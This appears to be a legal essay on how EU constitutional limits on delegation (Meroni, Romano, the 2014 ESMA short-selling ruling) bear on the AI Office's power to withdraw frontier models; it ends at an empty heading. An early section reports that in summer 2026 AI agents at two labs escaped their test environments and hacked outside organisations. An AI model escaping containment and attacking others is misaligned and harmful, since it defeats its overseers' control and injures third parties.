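# Whether EU law lets an AI agency make discretionary safety decisions on frontier models

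## What the AI Office is and why its discretion is a legal question

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. One part covers the most capable models, usually called frontier models. It lets officials in Brussels question the makers of these models, test the models, impose fines and, in the extreme case, order a model off the EU market. Most of this work falls to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. EU constitutional law limits how much discretion the Union's lawmakers may give other bodies, and the limits are tighter for some bodies than for others. So whether an AI agency may make discretionary safety decisions depends first on what kind of body it is.

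Suppose a company sells a model in Europe that, according to outside testers, can help a novice break into hospital networks. The company answers that its safeguards block such requests nearly every time. The decision to keep or withdraw the model could fall to elected lawmakers, the Commissioners voting together, a senior official in the AI Office, a separate expert agency (which does not exist yet) or a national regulator. The legal question is which of them may make it.

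The question became a practical one in the summer of 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers over model makers took effect on 2 August, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), this was the first time Brussels had publicly raised a recall over actual incidents. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes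 loom* (2026), but the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was still assessing the replies.

The lawmakers gave the Act its own vocabulary. A general-purpose AI model, in the definitions that make up the European Commission's *Article 3*, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, which is one reason Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A systemic risk is a risk specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to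 health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. (How much of that is measurement and how much is opinion remains in dispute.)

### The institutions

Everything the EU does needs a basis in one of its two founding Treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Treaties outrank ordinary legislation, so the EU's courts can strike down any part of a law that gives away a power the Treaties require lawmakers to keep, even if the law was passed correctly.

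Article 13 TEU, in the European Union's *Provisions on the Institutions* (2020), names the EU's main institutions. The three that matter most here are the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly; the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments; and the Commission. Parliament and the Council together are the legislature. In the ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a law and they adopt it jointly. The Commission then carries out much of what they adopt. It has one member from each of the 27 member states, who act together as the College. Thousands of civil servants work under the College in departments called directorates-general.

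The College answers collectively to Parliament. Under Article 17 TEU, Parliament votes on the whole Commission before it takes office and can later vote it out. The legal arguments rely heavily on this accountability, because it lets an elected body punish the Commission for unpopular choices.

EU agencies are further removed from the Commission. An agency such as the European Medicines Agency or the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has its own legal personality, meaning it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. The legislature creates agencies by ordinary law. The Treaties mention agencies in several places, but no article states in general terms how much power the legislature may give them.

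Under Article 291 TFEU, member states are by default responsible for carrying out binding EU law. For most AI products, the enforcer is a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether goods on sale are safe and lawful. General-purpose AI models are an exception, because the legislature gave the Commission exclusive power over them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in this because the EU's data protection law relies on 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff, and its enforcement has been slow and uneven.

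A company can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court in Luxembourg. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, also in Luxembourg, on points of law.

### Laws, delegated acts and decisions

Parliament and Council cannot settle every detail of a technical field in advance, and the EU Treaties give them two ways to leave matters to the Commission. With a delegated act under Article 290 TFEU, the Commission supplements or amends "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation, and may reserve the right to object or revoke the power. Under the AI Act, the Commission uses this procedure to change the computing-power threshold above which the law presumes a model to be among the most capable. With an implementing act under Article 291, the Commission sets uniform conditions for carrying out a law,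 and member states supervise the Commission under rules the legislature has fixed beforehand. The Commission uses implementing acts to set the detailed arrangements for testing models under the AI Act.

The legislature may not delegate the "essential elements" of an area, meaning the political choices of a law, and the Court of Justice enforces this limit. *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) describes a case about the EU's sea borders, where the Council had adopted rules allowing border guards to seize ships, detain people and take them to a particular place. The Court held that powers interfering so seriously with fundamental rights required the legislature's involvement. Granting the guards these powers was enough to require it, whether or not anyone's rights had suffered in practice.

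An order to take one named model off the market would be a decision binding only on the company that receives it, whereas delegated acts have general application, as laws do. Article 296 requires the order, like every EU legal act, to state its reasons. Those reasons matter a great deal to a judge who later has to work out why officials thought the model dangerous.

The company's main remedy is the action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU, in the text that the European Union (2012) published. It has two months to sue, and it can rely on four grounds:

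- lack of competence, which means that the body had no power to act;
- breach of an essential procedural requirement;
- breach of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application;
- misuse of powers.

If the court agrees, it annuls the act but does not make a new safety decision itself. People other than the addressee normally have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which a campaign group worried about a model would struggle to do. The action for annulment also covers binding acts of EU agencies. Türk (2025), in *Action against EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*, attributes the widening of its scope over successive Treaties partly to the growing number of bodies with power to adopt acts.

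The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows Parliament and Council to adopt measures for the "approximation" of national rules to make the single market work. If each member state wrote its own AI rules, a company would face 27 different regimes, so a common law removes obstacles to trade. The legislature has also used Article 114 to found agencies, including ESMA. The Court of Justice accepted this practice in 2006, when the United Kingdom challenged the EU's cybersecurity agency, reasoning that a specialised body can help common rules to work. But the wording of Article 114 is about bringing national laws closer together, and an order against a single company does not obviously do that. This objection came before the Court again in 2014.

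### The AI Office

The AI Office is less separate from the European Commission than its name suggests. The Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), months before the AI Act became law and without a vote in Parliament or Council. Article 1 places the Office inside the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, known as DG CONNECT, whose annual management plan also governs the Office. Its officials come from the same directorate-general. A footnote rules out even the status of a "European Office", a label in the EU's financial rules for certain administrative bodies that perform tasks across departments. In enforcement, the Office investigates, evaluates models and helps with "the preparation of decisions of the Commission", but the Decision gives it no power to make decisions of its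 own.

The AI Act did not change that, although many of its provisions confer powers on "the AI Office" by name. Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that references to it "shall be construed as references to the Commission". *Recital 164*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, provides that the AI Office should be able to investigate infringements, evaluate models and request measures from their makers, and the measures it mentions include withdrawing or recalling a model. Read alone, the passage looks like a grant of power to a specialised regulator, but a lawyer has to read "AI Office" there, as elsewhere in the Act, as "Commission". The legislature kept this definition when it amended the Act in 2026, as the amended *Article 3* shows.

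A company that wants to challenge a withdrawal order must sue the Commission, because the AI Office has no legal personality and cannot be a defendant. The College of Commissioners bears the political responsibility, even if no commissioner has read the test results. In law, nobody outside the Commission has received any power. The College can authorise one of its members or a senior official to adopt certain measures on its behalf, but these remain acts of the Commission.

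The European Commission's *European AI Office* page puts the Office's staff at more than 125. In a 2026 reply to a member of Parliament, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, put it at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That unit is one of six, and several of the others exist to promote AI. Under the 2024 Decision, the Office must also support faster development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. The people who would recommend taking a model off the market therefore share a department and a management plan with people whose job is to get more AI into use. This is lawful and common in the Commission, but it helps to explain why some would prefer an independent agency.

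### Discretion

Palumbo adopts a definition of discretion as the room for choice that a higher authority leaves to a decision-maker. A clerk who must issue a parking permit to every resident with a registered car has no discretion. Most officials have some, and EU lawyers divide discretion into two forms.

An engineer exercises technical discretion when judging whether an old bridge can still carry a twelve-tonne bus. The safety standard is fixed, but the evidence (rust, hairline cracks, a load test in bad weather) needs interpretation, and two competent engineers may reach different answers. They are still answering the same question, and a third engineer can check their work.

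A town council exercises political discretion when an engineer reports that a bridge is safe for now but ageing quickly. The council can close the bridge and cut off the school bus, repair it with money meant for the library, or keep it open for five more years and accept a small risk. No standard determines which choice is right. The council has to weigh competing interests, and voters who dislike the result can replace it.

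Palumbo reads the case law as treating a choice as political when it involves balancing conflicting interests and goes beyond a technical assessment that a court could review against objective criteria. He concedes that there are grey areas, and frontier models may well fall into one. In the hospital example, measuring how often the model gets into a replica of a hospital network is engineering work. Suppose it succeeds once in two hundred attempts. Deciding whether that is too often, when hospitals use the same model to find their own weak points, looks much more like the council's problem.

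### Inside the Commission or outside it

The AI Office is legally the Commission, so how much the Commission may decide through the Office is a different question from how much a separate agency could decide if the legislature created one.

The Treaties answer much of the question for the Commission, since they name it, make it answerable to Parliament and expressly provide for the legislature to confer powers on it. The remaining doubt is whether Parliament and the Council decided enough themselves before leaving the rest to the Commission. Palumbo argues that they may not have, because terms as open as "society as a whole" can leave both the companies and the Commission making political choices that belong to the legislature. One difficulty is that Article 290, the source of the "essential elements" rule, governs measures of general application, and an order against one model is not such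 a measure. Palumbo responds by treating the rule as one expression of a wider principle that political discretion stays with the legislature, whoever would otherwise receive it.

A separate agency would start from a weaker legal position. Articles 290 and 291 do not mention agencies as recipients of power, and Parliament cannot vote an agency's board out of office as it can the College of Commissioners. Agencies also have to satisfy the Meroni test, from a 1958 judgment, under which outside bodies may receive only clearly defined executive powers that a court can review strictly against objective criteria. Very roughly, the legislature could let an AI agency make technical assessments but not policy choices. If it moved the AI Office's powers to an independent agency, the agency's decisions would have to pass a stricter legal test, even if the same staff ran the same tests on the same models.

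## The Meroni and Romano judgments: the original limits on delegation

The Meroni test comes from a dispute over the price of scrap metal. In the 1950s, the High Authority, a forerunner of today's Commission, was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, the six-country organisation from which the EU grew. The Community's steelmakers needed more scrap than it could supply, and imported scrap cost more. Without intervention, the price inside the Community would have risen to the import price. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, uses the original case file to describe how the High Authority tried to prevent this.

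Every steel company paid a levy on each tonne of scrap it bought, and the proceeds reimbursed importers for the extra cost of imported scrap. As an invented example, if the industry buys 1,000 tonnes, of which 200 are imported at 150 a tonne and the rest cost 100 a tonne, the importers must get back 50 a tonne, or 10,000. That requires a levy of 10 on each of the 1,000 tonnes.

Two bodies in Brussels ran the scheme, the Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalisation Fund. Neither was a public authority, and Belgian private law governed both. According to Patrin, the larger steel companies mostly managed them. The two bodies set the rate for the whole industry, including those companies' smaller competitors. If a company did not pay, the High Authority could issue an enforceable demand.

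When two sister companies called Meroni, both medium-sized Italian steelmakers, did not pay, the High Authority ordered them to do so on 24 October 1956. One was billed about 55 million lire with no explanation of how the sum had been calculated. The companies sued for annulment in parallel cases, 9/56 and 10/56, which ended in almost identical judgments.

### The arguments on each side

Meroni complained first that the demands gave no reasons. It also argued that the High Authority had broken its duty to publish useful data, because Italian firms had to set their own prices for months without knowing the final levy. By Meroni's account, the levy eventually reached 30% of the cost of processing the scrap. Finally, it alleged a misuse of powers, saying that the Brussels bodies had set the average Community price too low and the import price too high, and so favoured larger firms over those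 that depended on local scrap. In the invented example, setting the Community price at 90 instead of 100 raises the levy from 10 to 12 a tonne without any change to the formula.

The High Authority at first answered that it could not explain the figures. It said that it adopted what the Brussels bodies sent "without being able to add anything thereto", and that explaining their figures would interfere with another body's powers. Meroni used this answer against it. If nobody could challenge the Brussels accounts, two private bodies held more power than the High Authority, whose own decisions any affected company could challenge in court.

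By its last written pleading, the High Authority had changed its defence. It now argued that its general decisions had already laid down the criteria for the levy and that the rest was a "simple calculation". Patrin thinks the change was probably due in part to Alberto Trabucchi, a law professor who had joined the defence in the summer of 1957 and later became a judge at the Court. The new position was safer because a body that only does arithmetic has no discretion to object to, but the Court mostly answered the earlier defence.

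### The Court's reasoning

The Court first had to decide whether Meroni could challenge the scheme, because the High Authority had set it up by general decisions, chiefly Decision 14/55, and the time limit for challenging those had passed. It held that a company may still plead that a general decision is unlawful when the authorities apply it to that company. Otherwise, every firm would have to check each new decision for clauses that might later harm it. Article 277 TFEU now provides a similar route, so the maker of an AI model subject to a withdrawal order could argue that the underlying provision of the AI Act was invalid.

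In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice considered the duties to give reasons and publish data before it turned to delegation. The High Authority's payment demands did not explain the sums, so no court could review them. The High Authority had also failed to publish data that commercial secrecy did not protect.

The High Authority's first defence, that it could neither add to the Brussels figures nor correct them, badly weakened its case on delegation because it implied that the Brussels bodies were making the decisions. The Court then reasoned that an authority cannot delegate powers different from those it has received. Had the High Authority fixed the levy itself, it would have had to state reasons, publish data and answer for the result in court. Decision 14/55 imposed none of these duties on the Brussels bodies, which gave them more freedom than the High Authority had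 and was enough to make the delegation unlawful.

Case 9/56 also concerned the Fund's own estimates of how much scrap the company had bought. When the Court asked what allowed the Fund to make them, the High Authority pointed to a decision of the Fund. The Court held that the delegating authority must delegate expressly and that a delegation cannot be presumed. It also held that estimates of this kind need precise rules that exclude arbitrary results.

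The judges could have stopped there, but they went on to ask how much power the High Authority could delegate even with every safeguard in place. They accepted that it could entrust some tasks to private bodies. But the Treaty set the Community several objectives, and Chamon, in *EU agencies* (2010), explains why this mattered. The Court doubted that anyone could pursue all the objectives at once in all circumstances, so reconciling them called for real discretion. (Regular supplies and low prices, for example, can pull in opposite directions.)

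The Court therefore distinguished two kinds of delegation. The first covers "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can review strictly against objective criteria set by the delegating authority. Delegating these powers changes little, because the criteria determine the result whoever applies them. The second covers discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy. The Court called this "an actual transfer of responsibility" because the delegate's choices replace those of the delegating authority.

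In Meroni, the Court based its ban on delegating discretionary powers on the "balance of powers" among the Community's institutions. The Treaty required each institution to pursue the common objectives within the limits of its own powers. The Court regarded this arrangement as a fundamental guarantee for the companies subject to the Treaty. That guarantee would offer them little protection if an institution could pass its discretion to a body the Treaty does not mention.

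The Court found that Decision 14/55 also failed on this count, because its text left the Brussels bodies wide discretion over economic policy. It annulled both demands for lack of reasons, for the failure to publish and because they rested on an unlawful delegation. It did not decide whether the Brussels bodies had overcharged Meroni or favoured larger firms.

The High Authority could have fixed some defects in the delegation by rewriting its decision to require the Brussels bodies to give reasons and answer to the Court. But it could not have delegated choices of economic policy, however it worded the decision. Much of the later argument about EU agencies is over whether that limit should remain.

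### Why the Court went so far

The Court could have ordered annulment on narrower grounds, as its adviser in the case, Advocate General Karl Roemer, had recommended. He noted that the Treaty neither allowed nor prohibited delegation, and he asked only that companies keep the legal protection it gave them. One way to secure this was to attribute whatever the private bodies did to the High Authority, and another was to leave the last word with it. Roemer saw that fixing the levy involved economic policy, but he would probably still have accepted the delegation if a court could have reviewed it.

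Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, compared the judgment with the parties' written submissions, which were not public until the Court opened its archives. The company Meroni had mentioned delegation only in passing, and neither side had mentioned the balance of powers. Jacques Rueff, the French economist and judge who prepared the case, saw that almost every complaint led back to the Brussels bodies, and his report directed his colleagues' attention to them. The Court then recast Meroni's complaint about discrimination as a question about how far an authority may delegate. The Court itself added the ban on delegating discretion and the balance of powers.

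Patrin suggests why a court that usually kept to technical trade disputes did this. Its members tended to favour competitive markets, and the case involved a small firm whose larger rivals helped to set its costs. The High Authority had also told them, in effect, that nobody could question the figures. Much of this is inference, because the judges deliberated in secret and about 14% of the file remains closed. Patrin leaves open what the Court would have decided if the High Authority had pleaded "simple calculation" from the start. The evidence of what the parties did and did not argue is much firmer, and it corrects earlier accounts. Chamon, writing before this archival work, had presented Meroni as arguing that the High Authority could not delegate its powers at all.

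The "balance of powers" has since become the principle of institutional balance. The EU's official legal website, EUR-Lex, defines it in *Institutional balance* as requiring each institution to act within the powers the Treaties give it and not encroach on those of another. No Treaty article states the principle. According to Galster's *Principle of the institutional balance in the jurisprudence of the Court*, the Court "discovered" it in 1958 and defined it only 32 years later. By then, the emphasis had moved from protecting companies against abuse of power to protecting institutions from one another.

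### Romano and the exchange rate

The second judgment concerned Giuseppe Romano, who was entitled to benefits in both Italy and Belgium. A Belgian insurance institution, INAMI, had to set his Italian pension against what it had already paid him, and the result depended on which day's exchange rate it used to convert lire into francs. The Administrative Commission on Social Security for Migrant Workers, a committee of government representatives, had adopted a decision that fixed the date. This committee was separate from the European Commission, although a Commission representative attended its meetings as an adviser. The labour tribunal in Brussels asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

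In *Romano v INAMI* (1981), the Court of Justice held that the Council could not empower an administrative committee to adopt "acts having the force of law". The Treaty at the time gave the Commission the task of implementing the Council's rules. It also provided for judicial review of the institutions' acts, but did not mention those of committees. The committee's decision could guide the national offices that paid pensions, but it could not bind them or the national courts.

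Romano added to Meroni because it depended on the legal force of the committee's decision, not on how much choice the committee had. A rule that fixes the date for an exchange rate leaves the official who applies it almost no choice, yet it governs every pension of that kind. In Meroni, each demand for the scrap levy bound a single company but rested on choices of economic policy. An AI agency could face both problems. A binding rule about which safety tests every developer must pass would resemble the exchange-rate decision in Romano, while an order against one model would raise the Meroni question of how much discretion the agency may have.

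*Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) records that lawyers came to read the two judgments together as meaning that EU agencies could not receive discretionary powers and, after Romano, could not adopt acts with the force of law. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) traces both limits to worries that delegation would upset the institutional balance and that the Court might be unable to supervise the delegate. The second worry mattered a great deal in Romano but has since lost force, because the action for annulment now expressly covers the binding acts of agencies.

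### Whether Meroni fits EU agencies

For decades hardly anyone cited Meroni. In the 1990s the legislature began to create many agencies, and lawyers looked for a limit on the powers it could give them. The Treaties set none, so they turned to the 1958 judgment. Koen Lenaerts was among the first to do so, in a 1993 article, and the European Commission later adopted the same reading in its policy papers. Whether a case about two private bodies can limit delegation to EU agencies has been disputed ever since.

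One objection is that agencies do not receive delegated power in the Meroni sense. The Coal and Steel Treaty gave the High Authority detailed powers of its own, which it then passed on. Under the later Treaties, national administrations did most of the implementing, so a new agency arguably takes over work from the member states rather than from an EU institution. This argument has some force for aviation safety or trade marks. It would help an AI agency much less, because the AI Act already gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, and moving them to an agency would take them from the institution that the Treaties made responsible. However, the legislature would be making that move, whereas in the 1958 case the executive gave away its own powers.

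Another objection, from Chamon, is that EU agencies are a different kind of body. The legislature creates an agency by a public regulation, with a defined mandate, whereas the Brussels bodies stood wholly outside the Community's structure. Chamon thinks this justifies a more generous approach to agencies. In its 2014 judgment on short selling, the Court acknowledged the difference but still applied the Meroni conditions to an agency.

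Chamon's main objection is that lawyers have misunderstood the purpose of *Meroni*. In this view, Roemer and the Court cared above all about companies' access to a judge, and the ban on discretion was a clumsy way to secure it. A year later, in *SNUPAT*, the Court treated a payment notice from the same Brussels bodies as a decision of the High Authority, so that the company could challenge it. This was one of Roemer's solutions, and it protected the company without the Court having to ask whether the notice involved discretion. Patrin's reading of the archives supports Chamon on this point.

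The history does not settle the matter, though. Judicial review is of limited use against a policy choice, because the judge has no objective criteria for finding it wrong. The Court's other reason, that discretion transfers responsibility, therefore still applies to an agency even if all its acts can be challenged. Voters and Parliament have little control over the people who made the choice, even if a company can sue the agency.

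Those who defend Meroni as a general principle can cite two judgments from 2005. In *Tralli*, the Court applied the doctrine to a delegation within the European Central Bank. In *Alliance for Natural Health*, a case about food supplements, it applied the doctrine to powers that the legislature had given the Commission. Chamon calls these references unfortunate because they stretch a rule about private bodies to delegations between and within Treaty institutions. Still, they show that the requirement of clearly defined powers applies to the Commission, and so to the AI Office, as well as to agencies.

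Stefan Griller and Andreas Orator accept that Meroni is good law but would let agencies exercise some discretion under tighter control, including a Commission veto. Chamon answers that the judgment bans wide discretion even when it is supervised. The veto would also be a formality unless the Commission had expertise to match the agency's, and the legislature usually creates agencies because the Commission lacks that expertise. Ronald van Ooik concludes that giving agencies real discretion would require a Treaty change.

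In *Schräder*, a 2008 case about the EU's plant variety office, the General Court accepted that the office had wide discretion in complex assessments, relying on earlier judgments about the Commission. Chamon treats this as a sign that practice has gone beyond what *Meroni* allows. But whether a plant is distinct enough to deserve protection is a technical question, and the office was not choosing between competing public interests. *Schräder* is therefore stronger evidence that agencies may exercise technical discretion than that they may make policy.

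The Commission has its own reasons for preferring a strict reading, since powerful agencies would compete with it. Romano Prodi, then its president, warned Parliament in 2000 about conflicting centres of power. In 2005 the Commission cited Meroni in a draft agreement with Parliament and the Council that would have barred future agencies from adopting general rules, arbitrating between public interests or exercising political discretion. The Council was unenthusiastic and the talks failed. Chamon criticised the draft for assuming a clear line between technical and political questions without specifying where it lay.

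## The ESMA short-selling judgment of 2014

In 2014 the Court of Justice applied both judgments to a modern EU agency in a case about short selling. A short seller sells shares they don't own, usually borrowed ones, and profits if the price falls before they buy them back. In a panic, heavy short selling of a bank's shares can push the price down further and frighten the bank's lenders.

The EU harmonised its rules on short selling in 2012, after the financial crisis. Regulation 236/2012 bans short sales by traders who have not secured the shares in advance and makes traders report large short positions (Mayer Brown, *The European Court's Dismissal Of The UK's Challenge*, 2014). National regulators have their own emergency powers, and Article 28 gives another to ESMA, the EU's agency for financial markets. The United Kingdom, then a member state, unsuccessfully opposed Article 28 during the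 legislative process and asked the Court to annul it in May 2012. Schammo (2014), in *Protecting the City of London*, counts this among four British challenges to EU financial measures that the government saw as threats to London's financial industry.

### What Article 28 allows

Under the text of Article 28 that ESMA publishes, the agency can require anyone with a net short position in a particular financial instrument to report the position to a regulator or disclose it to the public. It can also ban short sales and similar bets on a falling price, or attach conditions to them. ESMA may allow exceptions, for example for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time.

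ESMA may act only against a threat with cross-border implications, either to the sound and orderly working of financial markets or to the stability of all or part of the EU's financial system. National regulators must also have done nothing or too little about the threat. Suppose traders are betting heavily against banks in three countries and only two of the national regulators intervene. ESMA could step in even if the third had looked at the same facts and decided that a ban was unnecessary.

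Next, ESMA must consider how far the measure would reduce the threat or help regulators to monitor it. It must also consider whether the measure would create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which traders move their business to wherever the rules are loosest. Finally, it must consider whether the measure would harm the efficiency of markets out of proportion to its benefits. A ban can harm efficiency by driving traders away, which makes shares harder to buy and sell.

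Before acting, ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. ESMA must also send the proposed measure and the evidence for it to the national regulators concerned, normally at least 24 hours in advance, and publish its reasons on its website. The measure applies only to transactions entered into after it takes effect. It lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it, and a renewal must meet the same conditions. It prevails over any earlier emergency measure by a national regulator.

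### The United Kingdom's four pleas

The United Kingdom's main argument on delegation was that Article 28 failed the Meroni test. According to Mayer Brown, the UK said that ESMA had a large discretion over when to act and a wide choice of measures and exceptions, with significant consequences for economic policy. The UK also argued that the factors ESMA had to weigh were highly subjective. Two competent regulators could apply them to the same market at the same time and reach opposite results.

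The Court first distinguished ESMA, which the EU legislature had created, from the scrap-metal bodies of the 1950s, which were governed by private law. Article 28 also stayed within a general power to restrict dangerous financial activities that ESMA already had under its founding regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), a press summary, lists the conditions, the consultations and the three-month review, and adds that the Commission can specify in a delegated act which events count as a threat. The Court concluded that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, it denied that ESMA had a "very large measure of discretion".

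The second plea relied on Romano, the 1981 judgment that barred a committee from adopting acts with the force of law. A ban that covers every trader in the EU looks very much like such an act. The Court replied that the Treaties now allow agencies to adopt such acts. Article 263 TFEU opens agencies' binding acts to challenge, and Article 277 refers to acts of general application adopted by an agency, which would make no sense if agencies could not adopt any. The Court presented this result as compatible with Romano, whereas Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014), written for a member of the European Parliament, treats the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, as having overruled Romano. The wording of Article 277 supports the Court, although it leaves open what an agency's general acts may contain.

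The third plea was that Articles 290 and 291 TFEU list every permitted way to delegate powers. Neither article mentions agencies, so on this view the legislature could not empower ESMA to adopt general measures. The Court held that the list is not exhaustive. According to European Law Blog, the Court relied on the Treaty provisions on judicial review, which presuppose that agencies can hold powers. It also held that Article 28 matched neither kind of delegation. Article 28 was part of a set of rules equipping national regulators and ESMA to deal with crises in a field that needs specialised expertise.

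Repasi explains the Court's reasoning on Article 291 by distinguishing the member states' work from the agency's own. The article covers cases in which the EU steps in to do implementing work that belongs to the member states, whereas ESMA had a small task of its own within a network of national regulators. This makes sense of the ruling, but the Court did not discuss a drawback of letting agencies act outside Articles 290 and 291. The legislature's right to block delegated acts and the member states' supervision of implementing acts do not automatically apply to measures taken that way.

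### The dispute over Article 114

In its fourth plea, the United Kingdom argued that Article 114 TFEU, which is about bringing national rules closer together, could not support binding decisions against individual traders. Niilo Jääskinen, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice of the European Union, thought this plea should succeed, according to the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013). He did not object to agencies taking binding decisions under Article 114 as such, but asked whether the decisions contributed to harmonisation. ESMA could use its power when a national regulator had not acted as ESMA thought it should, and ESMA's decision then replaced the regulator's. In his view, this moved the decision from national to EU level without harmonising anything.

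Jääskinen agreed that the EU needed some power to intervene, because one regulator's inaction could damage banks in other countries. He proposed basing that power on Article 352 TFEU, which lets the EU pursue a Treaty objective where no other article gives it the power to act. Article 352 requires the member states to agree unanimously, and the Commission must draw the attention of national parliaments to any proposal based on it. Jääskinen regarded these requirements as a gain for democracy. Unanimity would also have given the United Kingdom a veto over a power it had already opposed, whereas Article 114 requires only a qualified majority in the Council.

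The Court rejected his advice. It held that the legislature may choose the method of harmonisation, especially in technically complex fields, and may leave implementation to an agency where it requires expertise and a quick response. General laws are sometimes not enough to keep the market uniform, so Article 114 also allows measures on a specific product and, if necessary, individual measures concerning that product. If each regulator reacted to a crisis in its own way, the differences could obstruct trade. This largely removes the doubt about whether Article 114 can support an order against a single AI company.

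Mayer Brown complains that the Court never dealt specifically with Jääskinen's argument. *The European Court of Justice selling us short* likewise finds the judgment disappointing because it is brief and does not engage fully with him. Repasi thinks that Jääskinen asked the wrong question, because the regulation had already harmonised the rules on short selling and the Court had only to ask whether ESMA's intervention helped the member states to apply them uniformly. This is a good answer to the claim that Article 28 harmonised nothing, but it is less convincing about a national regulator that ESMA overrides, which may have applied the common rules correctly and judged the danger to be smaller.

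Schammo's more practical explanation is that following Jääskinen would have had "dire" consequences for the EU's whole system of financial supervision. The Court had also interpreted Article 114 broadly in earlier cases, and it readily accepted the reasons the legislature gave in the regulation's preamble.

### Whether the criteria really confined ESMA

Jääskinen and the Court agreed that Article 28 satisfied *Meroni*, but they applied a looser test than the 1958 judgment had. *Meroni* required powers that judges could subject to "strict review in the light of objective criteria". In 2014 the Court dropped the word "strict" and asked whether judges could review ESMA's powers "in the light of the objectives" that the legislature had set. A criterion such as a fixed fall in a share price lets a judge see that an agency has made a mistake, whereas an objective such as financial stability mostly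 lets a judge check what the agency was trying to do.

Article 28 sets some firm limits. ESMA cannot keep a ban in place for a fourth month without renewing it, and it cannot seize a trader's assets or close a stock exchange, because the article provides for neither. The conditions for imposing a ban are less firm. Mayer Brown points out that the regulation has no criteria for judging whether a threat exists or whether national measures are adequate. The Commission's delegated regulation was meant to help ESMA judge whether a threat exists, but its definition includes events that could reasonably be expected to lead to serious financial problems, which in turn may lead to instability. ESMA therefore has to predict both whether an event will cause such problems and whether those problems may cause instability.

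Article 28 requires ESMA only to take into account how far a measure avoids creating a risk of arbitrage or harming market efficiency. A ban that created some risk of arbitrage would therefore not be unlawful for that reason alone. Some descriptions of the judgment make these limits look tighter than they are. Repasi lists the absence of both effects among the conditions for a measure, and the Court's press summary says ESMA must "ensure" their absence.

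The requirement to weigh a ban's benefits against its harm to market efficiency also fits poorly with *Meroni*. The Court there treated reconciling competing objectives as the kind of choice that an institution must not delegate, and ESMA has to reconcile stability with efficiency every time it considers a ban. Jääskinen argued that the legislature had made the essential value judgments itself, by deciding that emergency bans are acceptable in principle, for what purpose, and for how long. ESMA had to decide whether the emergency had arrived and which of the permitted measures suited it. That is a fair description of Article 28, and it offers a more useful dividing line than the Court's list of conditions. But ESMA's task still involves more than the "simple calculation" that the High Authority had claimed in the 1950s.

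Most commentators accept that the Court relaxed the Meroni test, but they disagree about how much of it is left. Mayer Brown calls the reasoning "skeletal" and thinks the decision appears to deprive Meroni of all real effect. The firm expected lawmakers to cite the judgment when giving agencies further discretion, perhaps without the Commission's endorsement. Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, sees unequivocal support for a broad view of the EU's competence. Simoncini (2025) says the doctrine has eroded both in practice and in the case law. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) welcomes the more flexible test.

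Other commentators put more weight on what the Court kept of Meroni. Schammo thinks the Court was unwilling to abandon the doctrine but is also unlikely to strike down many delegations under it. Mendes (2016) reads the judgment as allowing agencies discretionary powers if those powers are precisely delineated and subject to judicial review. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) says the Court had to stress how narrowly the law circumscribed ESMA's power to uphold it. The United Kingdom's barristers belonged to those chambers, so this is partly the losing side's interpretation. It is also accurate, and opponents of an agency with more loosely drafted powers would be sure to argue it.

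Much depends on whether ESMA's power had to be a last resort. Repasi argues that it did not. He reads the judgment as mainly requiring that the power be clearly and precisely defined, and he thinks the legislature could give an agency everyday powers on the same terms. But the Court mentioned the failure of national regulators among the limits that satisfied Meroni, and it described Article 28 as a last resort when discussing Article 114. Repasi's reading is possible, but it goes further than the Court did.

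Before the case began, Schammo (2011) criticised the legislature for giving ESMA its powers without explaining how they complied with the limits on delegation, which left readers to guess what lawmakers intended. He wanted lawmakers to justify such powers openly when they created them. In 2014 the Court largely supplied the justification itself.

### Guidelines and the FBF judgment

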